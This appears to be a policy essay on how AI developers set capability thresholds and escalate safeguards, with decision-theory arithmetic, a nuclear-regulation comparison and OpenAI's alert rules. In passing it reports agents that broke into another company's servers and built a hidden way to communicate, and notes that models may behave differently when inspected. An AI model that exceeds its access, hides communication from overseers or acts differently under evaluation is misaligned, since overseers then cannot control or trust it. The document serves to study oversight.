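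Google DeepMind builds its policy around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no protective measures. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations", followed by a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The company says it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of that update, welcomed the new levels but objected that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

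Anthropic used to have the most mechanical system. Its AI Safety Levels were packages of protections, and crossing a threshold obliged the company to adopt the next package. The company also promised to pause if it could not do so in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped much of this structure. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), pairs each threshold with measures Anthropic plans to take itself and a more demanding standard it recommends for the whole industry. That standard would require a developer to make a strong argument that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

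All three companies thus leave room for judgement between the test result and the grade. This is hard to avoid, because so many of the tests above were faulty. A company that relied only on its scores would have to act on Astra's perfect mark in ExploitBench and ignore the 63 percent in biology. But room for judgement also means that two companies with the same results can reach different grades, and that a company that wants to release a model has some freedom in interpreting its own evidence.

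### Alert thresholds and the margin beneath the danger

An alert threshold is a test result, set below the dangerous level, at which a company starts to act. For biology, OpenAI usually sets it by giving the test to expert scientists and taking the score that 80 percent of them fail to beat. It treats a model that scores higher as possibly able to help novices. The system card reports four such results for Astra.

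| Test | Alert threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Unwritten know-how for biological weapons | 80% (experts' consensus answers) | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Three of the four adjusted scores exceed their thresholds, and OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Nobody knows how far any of these thresholds is from the level at which a model becomes dangerous. A model can outscore most virologists on written questions and still be poor at guiding a beginner through lab work.

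Where a company can measure the distance, simple arithmetic gives the least it can safely be. Suppose that a model just misses the alert threshold in one round of tests. Nobody looks again until the next round. The company then needs time to evaluate the results and more time to put its protections in place, and ability may grow throughout. The margin must therefore satisfy

margin ≥ rate of progress × (time between tests + time to evaluate + time to prepare) + allowance for tests that understate ability.

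The rise in OpenAI's hacking scores from 27 to 76 percent in three months is a rate of about 16 percentage points a month. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the danger begins at 80 percent, that evaluation takes two weeks and that preparation takes a month. With monthly testing, the margin has to be about 41 points, even with no allowance for understated ability, so the alert threshold is 39 percent. With tests every three months the margin grows to about 74 points. The alert threshold then falls to 6 percent, and almost any competent model would set it off. (Percentage scores are a crude scale for this, because the last few tasks are usually harder than the first few, and the rise came in jumps from one model to the next.)

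Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold margin in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Effective compute grows by multiplication, so a company whose effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year needs a margin of at least *g* to the power *t*, where *t* is the total delay in years. Anthropic illustrates ordinary progress with a ninefold increase in a year. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows ninefold twice in a year, which is an 81-fold increase.

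A sixfold margin lasts almost ten months at the ordinary rate of ninefold a year, and less than five at the doubled rate of 81-fold a year. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because it thought rushing made the tests worse. If evaluation and preparation add another three months, the company needs a 5.2-fold margin at the ordinary rate and a 27-fold margin at the doubled rate. Doubling the speed of progress squares the required margin, so a threshold that was safe one year can be far too high the next.

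Anthropic also had trouble establishing its margin. In one domain it had not designed its tests to show a sixfold gap, and Anthropic says its methods could not predict such gaps with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough estimates.

A company can narrow the margin without taking more risk if it tests more often or prepares its protections beforehand. Preparation is probably better, because ready protections can take effect as soon as the evidence arrives. The alert threshold can then be set closer to the danger, and fewer harmless models will trip it. Tests tied to training compute, which the EU Code allows for, become more frequent when training speeds up, but preparing protections still takes calendar time.

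### The "cannot rule out" standard

A company looks harder at a model that crosses an alert threshold, but the closer look may also be inconclusive. The company then needs a rule for whether to restrict the model only when there is good evidence of danger, or to restrict it unless there is good evidence of safety. The "cannot rule out" standard takes the second approach. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its ordinary protections only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

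Restrictions can require proof that a model is dangerous, or they can apply whenever the company cannot rule danger out. The choice matters only for models that are neither plainly harmless nor plainly dangerous. If restrictions require proof, a company that tests carelessly finds little and can go ahead. Under "cannot rule out", careless testing leaves the restrictions in place, so the company has a reason to pay for better tests. This standard also suits dangers where a miss would be much worse than a false alarm.

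The main objection is that no number of tests can prove that an ability is absent. Someone has to decide how much doubt is tolerable, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks do not state this as a probability. One company might say that it "cannot rule out" a danger it considers 2 percent likely, while another might say so only when the odds are even. As models improve, tests that used to rule out a danger no longer do. Eventually a company may be unable to rule it out for any new model, and the precaution would become permanent.

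Anthropic came close to this with its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to describe the risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly stronger, so that less would depend on the disputed judgement.

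This worked because a report takes little effort, so a company can repeat it for every model. A training halt based on the same standard would be hard to end, because the company would need the proof of safety that it could not produce in the first place. So "cannot rule out" is a good trigger for measures that a company could keep in place for years. Drastic measures with this trigger need an additional provision, such as a deadline for better tests or a lighter measure to fall back on.

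### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in 2025

In early 2025 Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the ASL-3 protections, but that one of its next models might. It then began to build them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). When it tested Claude Opus 4 that spring, it could not yet say whether the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released the model in May with the new protections switched on.

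Filters blocked extended help with such weapons and left most other uses alone, although they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. The file of model weights is very large, so under this limit a thief would need long enough to copy it that someone could notice. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could release Opus 4 without first resolving the uncertainty. It reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

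The question of whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections lost its importance before anyone answered it publicly. By July 2026, Anthropic's policy promised to maintain or improve those protections for its models in general, as a standing plan for the threat from known chemical and biological weapons. The company had newer and more capable models by then, so a finding that Opus 4 had been harmless would have changed little.

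OpenAI took a similar step in biology. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the High level and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could do tasks on a computer, and treated it as High without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm.

More than a year later the evidence was still inconclusive. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that, based on the four tests in the table above, Astra should "precautionarily be treated as High" in biology, and that laboratory studies might yet change this conclusion. Such studies measure how much a model helps people do real laboratory work, which is much closer to the danger than a written test. But they are slow, and new models arrive before the studies can establish whether the old ones are dangerous. If the precaution was a false alarm,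 OpenAI has been running unnecessary filters and wrongly blocking questions since 2025, which is probably tolerable for the sake of guarding against a biological attack.

### Astra, August and September 2026

The Astra case moved much faster. In early August, OpenAI concluded from a few days of test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

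OpenAI announced the finding and its first security measures on 7 August, without waiting for a final grade. This followed its framework, which also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts to be Critical. But there was no ready-made standard for that level, so OpenAI had to design much of the response after the warning.

Over the next three weeks OpenAI collected stronger evidence. Astra might have seen the ExploitBench flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In the expert-led tests, it broke into the browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. The experts supervised but could not offer ideas or steer the research. On 1 September OpenAI declared the model Critical.

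This settled the grade for OpenAI's purposes, and the precaution is the only one of the three that later evidence clearly supported. A strict reader could still object that the published demonstrations cover a browser and an operating system, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular's results included no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This disagreement over where the threshold lies hardly affects the case for precautions, because a model that can break into ordinary phones and databases is dangerous enough to justify them.

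Confirming the danger did not lead to a tougher response. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that its safeguards were now sufficient and that it would release Astra soon. This follows from its framework, under which a high grade requires the company to have certain protections but does not forbid the model. OpenAI's restrictions were therefore tightest during the period when it was least sure.

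### A threshold that a forecast can meet

One of Anthropic's thresholds allows the company to act on a forecast. It covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research so much that every other danger arrives sooner. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as in the fastest extended period of progress before AI contributed significantly, with automated research as a plausible cause of much of the increase.

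After readers found the earlier wording ambiguous, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the doubling refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make AI advance twice as fast.

Outsiders would find such a judgement hard to check. Anthropic has to discuss in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, but it may redact details of its training methods from the public version. Those details could be some of the best evidence of how much AI is speeding up the research.

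A forecast can reasonably count as evidence here because faster research shortens the time available for every other response. By the arithmetic above, doubling the rate of research squares the margin a company needs. If Anthropic waited to observe the doubling across several generations of models, it would learn that its margins were too small only after they had failed. However, Anthropic makes the forecast itself and can choose when to make it. It's also unclear what would show that the forecast was wrong.

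The consequences of crossing this threshold are modest compared with the danger. Models over it count as "highly capable", and if Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report on such a model, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. The policy also calls for ambitious security research, AI analysis of records from all critical development work, and systematic checks of the models' behaviour. Reaching the threshold does not by itself stop anything, though Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

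OpenAI defines its threshold for the same danger differently. A model reaches its High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. In September, OpenAI judged Astra to be below that level. On one test, Astra fixed 78 percent of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days, which was still under the company's alert threshold. Because the definitions differ so much, a model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's.

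### The Action Matrix for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves much less to be decided at the time. Since 2000 it has graded the performance of nuclear power plants with colours. The grades come from figures that the plants report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and from faults that NRC inspectors find. For faults that could contribute to a reactor accident, the colour depends mainly on how much the fault raises the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, from one in a million to one in 100,000 is white, from there to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything larger is red.

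The NRC then looks up the plant's colours in a table called the Action Matrix. In simplified form:

| The plant's grades | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections |
| One or two white | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| One yellow, or three white in related areas | A broader extra inspection and meetings with more senior officials |
| One red, or several yellow | An extensive inspection of the plant, and possibly formal orders |
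| Unacceptable performance overall | The plant may not operate |

A plant's owner knows in advance how the NRC will respond to a white finding, and the NRC does not have to invent a response or defend its severity each time, so any argument is about which colour the finding should get. However, no formula determines when the highest level of response applies, because "unacceptable" is a judgement, and senior officials can approve departures from the table.

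The system works because the NRC can quantify risk. Engineers have detailed models of each plant, and they know from thousands of reactor-years of experience how often pumps, valves and generators fail. They can therefore estimate how much a broken pump adds to the chance of an accident. The plants change slowly, so the NRC has time to spend months deciding on a colour. It also has inspectors permanently at the plants and the legal power to shut a plant down.

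AI developers have nothing like this for their models. Nobody knows how much a score of 63 percent in virology adds to the yearly probability of a biological attack, so an AI company's "High" and "Critical" ratings describe a model's abilities without estimating the risk. Three weeks was a long time in Astra's development. The companies also grade their own models, and a model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it is being inspected.

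Problems can be missed even when the numbers are good. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant had been rated green, and the matrix had triggered no response to the leak because inspections had not found it.

The lower rows of the matrix would be the easiest for AI regulators to borrow. A white finding leads to another inspection, which imposes so little burden that a somewhat wrong grade matters little. A fixed rule that any unexplained breach of a test's limits brings in an outside team within days would not require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The missing numbers matter most in decisions to close a plant or halt a training run, and the NRC also relies on judgement when deciding whether to close a plant.

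## Where to set the thresholds

AI developers lack the nuclear regulator's numbers, but they can still work out how their thresholds would depend on those numbers. The calculation shows which guesses matter most and how wrong those guesses can be before the ladder leads to bad decisions.

### When to move up a rung

Weather forecasters have long used a simple version of the calculation called the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström in 1922. Suppose a road authority can spend 1 unit on gritting a road, or do nothing and lose 20 units if ice forms. If gritting prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of ice is above 1/20, or 5 percent.

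A ladder complicates this in two ways. Most measures avert only part of the loss, and the alternative to each rung is usually the rung below it, not doing nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real and *L* the loss if it is real and nobody responds. Each rung has a total cost *c*, which includes the measures below it, and averts a share *r* of the loss. The company pays *c* whether or not the danger is real, so its expected total cost is

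*c* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*)

Moving up a rung raises the first part and lowers the second. The company comes out ahead when the reduction is larger than the increase, which means that it should step up when

*p* > (extra cost) / (*L* × extra share averted)

The following example is invented, and its figures are not estimates for any real model. The loss *L* is 10,000 units.

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Step up to it when *p* exceeds | Expected total at *p* = 2% | Expected total at *p* = 10% |
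|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | – | 200 | 1,000 |
| Reporting | 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 181 | 901 |
| Access limits | 20 | 40% | 0.63% | **140** | 620 |
| Deployment hold | 120 | 70% | 3.3% | 180 | **420** |
| Training halt | 600 | 90% | 24% | 620 | 700 |

Reporting is worthwhile at a probability of one in a thousand because it costs so little. The halt has a high threshold because it costs 480 more than the hold and prevents only another fifth of the loss.

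If the company could only do nothing or halt, it should halt above 600 / (10,000 × 0.9), or 6.7 percent. At 2 percent it would do nothing, for an expected total of 200, while with the ladder it could limit access and lower the total to 140. At 10 percent it would halt, for a total of 700, while with the ladder it could use a hold instead, for a total of 420.

Each rung needs a higher threshold than the one below it, or one of the rungs is useless. If the hold averted only 45 percent of the loss, the company would prefer it to access limits only at a probability of 20 percent or more, but would prefer a halt to the hold from 11 percent. It should then drop the hold and move straight from access limits to a halt at 11.6 percent.

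The answer also depends on whose costs and losses go into the formula. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to Britain's four colours of weather warning, using rain forecasts for Devon. It uses one invented set of losses for a member of the public and another for a forecaster, whose main loss from a mistake is embarrassment. Under the best rule for the public, forecasters issue a red warning in the three wettest of eight forecast categories, but under the best rule for the forecaster they never issue one. This is because a false red warning is so embarrassing and forecasts of heavy rain are so uncertain.

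An AI company may be in a similar position to the forecaster. Suppose it bears the full cost of each measure but only a tenth of the loss, and outsiders bear the rest. In its own calculation *L* is 1,000, and every threshold is ten times as high. It would hold a release only above 33 percent. Its threshold for a halt would be 240 percent, so it would not halt even if it were certain of the danger.

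### What an alarm does to the probability

Suppose 1 in 200 new models is dangerous. Before any testing, *p* is 0.5 percent, so the company in the example should only report. It then runs a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models but also flags 10 percent of harmless ones.

Among 10,000 such models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 995 of the 9,950 harmless models, so only 40 of the 1,035 alarms are genuine. After a positive result, *p* is 3.9 percent, which is enough for a deployment hold.

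The company then runs a second, independent test with the same error rates on the flagged models. The test clears 8 of the 40 dangerous ones and about 896 of the 995 harmless ones, so *p* is 0.9 percent for a model with one positive and one negative result. The company can replace the hold on such a model with access limits, though it may want a lower threshold for relaxing a measure than for imposing it, to avoid switching back and forth. If the second test is also positive, *p* rises to 24.3 percent, just enough for a halt.

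About 96 percent of first alarms are false, yet the company is right to respond to all of them. Holding the 1,035 flagged models costs 124,200 units but saves 280,000 by averting 70 percent of the loss in the 40 real cases. Someone who looked only at the false alarms would conclude that the policy had failed.

The choice between the hold and access limits is much closer. After one positive result, the expected total is 386 units for doing nothing, 252 for access limits and 236 for the hold. If the hold had extra costs of more than 16 units, access limits would be the better choice. Lost credibility could be such a cost. *The boy who cried wolf*, by Roulston and Smith, extends the cost-loss model to people who do not always comply with warnings.

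### When tests share their mistakes

The jump from 3.9 to 24.3 percent holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. Errors in tests of AI models are often correlated, because leaked answers in the training data or a model's awareness of being tested can distort several tests at once.

In the extreme case the second test always repeats the first result, and *p* stays at 3.9 percent however often the company runs it. With partial correlation, the chance that the second test flags a harmless model, given that the first one did, is

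*f* + *ρ* × (1 − *f*)

where *f* is the ordinary false-alarm rate and *ρ* is the correlation, from 0 for independent tests to 1 for identical ones. With *f* at 10 percent and *ρ* at 0.39, this chance is 45 percent. The same formula raises the chance of flagging a dangerous model again from 80 to 88 percent. After two positives *p* is then only about 7 percent, so the company should keep the hold and not halt.

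The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who measured how often nine AI models from seven families made the same mistakes. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example whether one sentence implied or contradicted the other, and Kohli compared its answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is

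*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

which for nine judges comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Judging sentences is a long way from testing for dangerous abilities, so the correlation between safety tests could be much higher or lower.

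Shared mistakes also make a clean record less reassuring. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) shows that if two auditors each miss a fraction *m* of problems, the fraction both miss rises steadily with the correlation between their errors, from *m*² when the errors are independent to *m* when they are fully correlated. In the example, each test misses 20 percent of dangerous models. Two such tests would both miss 4 percent if their errors were independent, but about 10 percent if the correlation were 0.39.

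Developers increasingly use AI to check AI, as the investigators of the July attack did when they had agents do much of the reading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore choose a different kind of test, even if it is somewhat less accurate. For the most important checks, *Who Audits Whom* recommends a deterministic program, which applies fixed rules, over another AI model.

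However, if the correlation is the same for dangerous and harmless models, it makes a negative result after a positive one rarer but just as informative. Such a result still brings *p* down to 0.9 percent.

### When to stop testing

A company with an ambiguous result can escalate, clear the model or test again. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule for this kind of choice during the Second World War, for use in testing military equipment, and described it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

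After each test, the company calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its results so far if the model is dangerous divided by their probability if it is harmless. In the example, a positive result multiplies the ratio by 80/10, or 8, and a negative result multiplies it by 20/90, or about 0.22. The company chooses a false-alarm rate *α* and a miss rate *β* that it can tolerate. It escalates once the ratio reaches (1 − *β*)/*α*, clears the model once the ratio falls to *β*/(1 − *α*), and otherwise keeps testing.

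If the company tolerates a rate of 5 percent for both errors, the two limits are 19 and 0.053. Two positives give a ratio of 64, so the company escalates. Two negatives give 0.049, so it clears the model. One of each gives 1.8, which is between the limits, so it tests again. After two tests, the company clears 81 percent of harmless models and escalates on 1 percent of them. It wrongly clears 4 percent of dangerous models and escalates on 64 percent. If it tolerates a miss rate of only 1 percent, two positives are still enough to escalate, but it needs four negatives in a row to clear a model.

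Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's, as Armitage recounts in *Sequential Analysis*. The proof assumes that the observations are independent. The test is practical only when results arrive quickly, which rules out most laboratory studies of whether a model helps novices. Because some models could give mixed results for a long time, testers may need the cut-off Wald suggested, at which they take whichever decision then looks best.

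Armitage also objects that Wald's approach provides no clear way to choose *α* and *β*. The step-up formula provides one if the company is willing to guess *p* before the tests. If that guess is 0.5 percent, *p* reaches the 24 percent threshold for a halt when the likelihood ratio is about 63, and falls below the 0.1 percent threshold for reporting when the ratio is about 0.2. Between those limits, the company following Wald's rule would only keep testing. With a ladder, access limits or a hold can reduce the danger in the meantime, so the company can test for longer.

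Auditors rarely repeat one fixed test. They probe where things have already gone wrong, and they stop when they think they have seen enough. This makes conventional significance tests unreliable, because someone who keeps checking after every observation will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing is wrong.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, get around the problem by treating an audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets that the model will do badly on chosen kinds of input. If the model meets the required standard on every sizeable group of inputs, no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is then at most 5 percent, whatever the auditor tests and whenever they stop. An auditor who reaches 20 units can therefore declare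 that the model has failed. In some of their experiments, about 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

Zhou and colleagues run a second set of bets against the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failure. Winning these bets means that the model has passed this particular audit. Passing shows that the model is sound in general only if the strategy would have found any failure that existed, so a weak audit can reveal a failure but can't establish that the model is sound.

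### Keeping options open

The step-up formula compares measures as if the company chose only once. In practice, the company can often wait for more evidence, but it can use that evidence only if it has not already done something irreversible.

Suppose that a company puts the probability of danger at 2 percent and would gain 250 units by publishing a model's weights. Publishing a dangerous model would lose 10,000 units, so publishing now has an expected loss of 200 and an expected net gain of 50. The company could instead wait a month, losing 20 units to the delay, run the test from the example and publish only if the result is negative. It would then publish 88.6 percent of the time, for an expected gain of about 222. There is a 0.4 percent chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it, for an expected loss of 40. After subtracting the 20 units for the delay, the expected net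 gain is about 162.

If the company waited without running the test, it would be only 30 ahead. The other 132 units are quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. (Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from a related measure, the net advantage of waiting, which is 112 here.) Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry introduced it separately the same year. A developer who builds on a wilderness cannot restore it, so leaving it alone has extra value while people may still learn how much it is worth.

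The prospect of learning more does not always justify stronger precautions now. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) modelled a society that consumes something that may turn out to be toxic, with harm that grows as consumption accumulates. If science will soon reveal the damage, people have a reason to consume more now, because they can adjust later, but also a reason to consume less, because bad news may force them to cut back sharply.

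Which reason is stronger depends on how people value consumption, described by a utility function *v*. Better information leads to more caution now only if

−*v*‴/*v*″ ≥ 2 × (−*v*″/*v*′)

The left side measures prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is riskier. The expression in brackets on the right measures risk aversion. For one common family of utility functions, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion is below 1, and Gollier and colleagues note that estimates range from 0.1 to 100. When the condition holds, irreversible damage strengthens the case for caution. In one of their simulations, the prospect of better information cut present consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when society could not remove the toxic substance. If the condition fails, the effects of irreversibility and the prospect of better information can work against each other.

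Restrictions can cause irreversible losses too. Gollier and colleagues cite Kolstad's observation that a society that builds pollution controls and then learns that the damage is small cannot instantly get its investment back. Similarly, an AI company could lose its lead over competitors during a halt and never regain it. Such losses belong in *c* and also give the company a reason to look for more evidence before halting.

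After two positive tests in the example, a halt and a hold have nearly the same expected total, 843 and 850. The company could keep the hold while it runs a third independent test. It would then halt if the result were positive, which would raise *p* to 72 percent, and keep the hold if the result were negative, which would lower *p* to 6.7 percent. This plan reduces the expected total to about 590, so the third test is worth roughly 250 units, minus its cost.

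That calculation assumes no harm occurs while the company waits. If the model could do damage within days, or is becoming more dangerous as it trains, a short pause during the test would be safer. A week's pause is far less disruptive than a full halt, and the company can still choose afterward whether to resume or halt fully.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Everything above depends on *p*, which some critics think nobody can know for the gravest dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways to justify an estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from theory, as astronomers do for asteroids using physics, but no comparable theory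 covers technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Those judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among experienced forecasters was 0.38 percent.

A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of small probabilities are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. The lower rungs of the ladder have thresholds below 1 percent, so a company that relied on the second forecaster would put access limits on every model and couldn't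 detect the mistake from the forecaster's record.

Their objection concerns governments, which have to justify restrictions to people who may reasonably reject the forecast. They do not say that such probabilities are meaningless in principle, and they accept that forecasts may be useful to companies making their own decisions. They also think forecasts of nearer milestones, such as test scores, can be informative. The *p* in a ladder is usually closer to these nearer forecasts, because it concerns one model and one danger over a fairly short period.

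Even so, it is partly a guess. To confirm that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, a company would need many models it already knew to be dangerous. The usual reply is that a ladder needs only a rough probability, since the company is choosing among a few measures. The table below tests this by changing one input of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Before any test | After one positive | After two positives |
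|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reporting | Hold | Halt |
| Initial probability 0.25%, not 0.5% | Reporting | Access limits | Hold |
| Initial probability 1% | Access limits | Hold | Halt |
| Initial probability 5% | Hold | Halt | Halt |
| Test flags 20% of harmless models, not 10% | Reporting | Access limits | Hold |
| Hold averts 50% of the loss, not 70% | Reporting | Access limits | Halt |
| Halt costs 1,200, not 600 | Reporting | Hold | Hold |
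| Loss 5,000, not 10,000 | Reporting | Access limits | Hold |
| Loss 20,000 | Access limits | Hold | Halt |
| Loss 1,000,000 | Halt | Halt | Halt |

Each threshold in the example is at least five times the one below it, so halving or doubling an input never moves the response by more than one rung. The company can misjudge *p* by a factor of up to five and still be at most one rung off.

Such mistakes also do fairly little harm. Suppose the true probability is 2 percent but the company believes it is 10 percent. With the ladder, it imposes a hold when access limits would have been best, which adds 40 units to its expected loss. If it could only do nothing or halt, it would halt when it should have done nothing, which would add 420 units.

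The reply fails for larger errors. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. In the example, the first figure is at the threshold for reporting and the second is just above the threshold for a halt. People who disagree that much will not agree on which response to take, however carefully the company designs its graduated responses.

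A very large *L* causes a similar problem. At 1,000,000 units, the company halts before it has run any tests. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs any doubt about the odds. Economou and colleagues found that their weather rule was most sensitive to the ratio of cost to loss, while sampling error in their estimated probabilities had little effect. AI companies' probability estimates are far less reliable than the Met Office's, but the result is a reason to debate *c*, *L* and *r* as openly as *p*.

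The dispute matters little for reporting, because the company wastes only 1 unit if the danger is negligible, while a halt based on a guess can waste 600 units. Reporting fits Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice that governments should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Lohn proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence for the danger is and how strong the evidence against it is, and counting whatever is left out of 100 percent as ignorance. One expert might have 25 percent of the evidence for a catastrophe, 75 percent against and no ignorance. Another might have 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against and 99.6 percent ignorance. Both would state a probability of 25 percent, because that is the share of their evidence that points to danger, and the step-up formula would treat them alike. But the first expert has little left to learn, so the company has to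 choose between a hold and a halt using what it already knows. Almost any good test could change the second expert's answer, so in that case the company should impose measures that it can easily lift and spend the time on testing.

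## Who decides, and how fast

A threshold only helps if someone acts when a model crosses it. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July 2026, six days before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and then resumed testing. A company can let a machine start a measure automatically, have the measure start by default unless a person shows in time that it is unnecessary, or leave people to weigh each case and act once they are persuaded.

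### Automatic stops, defaults and case-by-case judgement

Case-by-case judgement suits evidence that nobody foresaw. OpenAI relied on it in August, when it paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security standard. A rule written a year earlier could not have specified which work to pause, because the standard did not exist. But under this approach, nothing happens until the right people have the evidence, understand it and agree. In early July OpenAI's leaders did not know that the agents had built a way to communicate, so they saw no strong reason to stop.

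An automatic stop does not require people to agree first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out precautions for each stage from training to public release. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI trains its models in environments without internet access, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A machine can act on this trigger because a model in such an environment has no legitimate reason to be online. Most warning signs, such as Astra's perfect score in ExploitBench, are harder to interpret.

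The 30-minute rule OpenAI announced in August lies between the two. It applies to top-priority alerts, which report a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Unless the safety, security and research teams can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they should pause the activity. The monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers every use of the model with tools.

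OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a training run, whereas ordinarily someone who wants to stop one has to show that something is wrong with it. The rule changes the outcome only for alerts that staff cannot settle within half an hour. Suppose that out of 100 top-priority alerts, staff confirm 5, dismiss 60 and cannot settle the other 35 in that time. They would pause 40 activities under the rule, but only 5 if they needed proof of danger.

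If only one of the 35 unsettled alerts is real, the extra pauses are worthwhile when letting that activity continue would do more than 35 times the damage of a pause. An agent breaking into another company's servers easily meets this standard if a pause means losing a few hours of computing. The standard is harder to meet for a training run that occupies a whole data centre.

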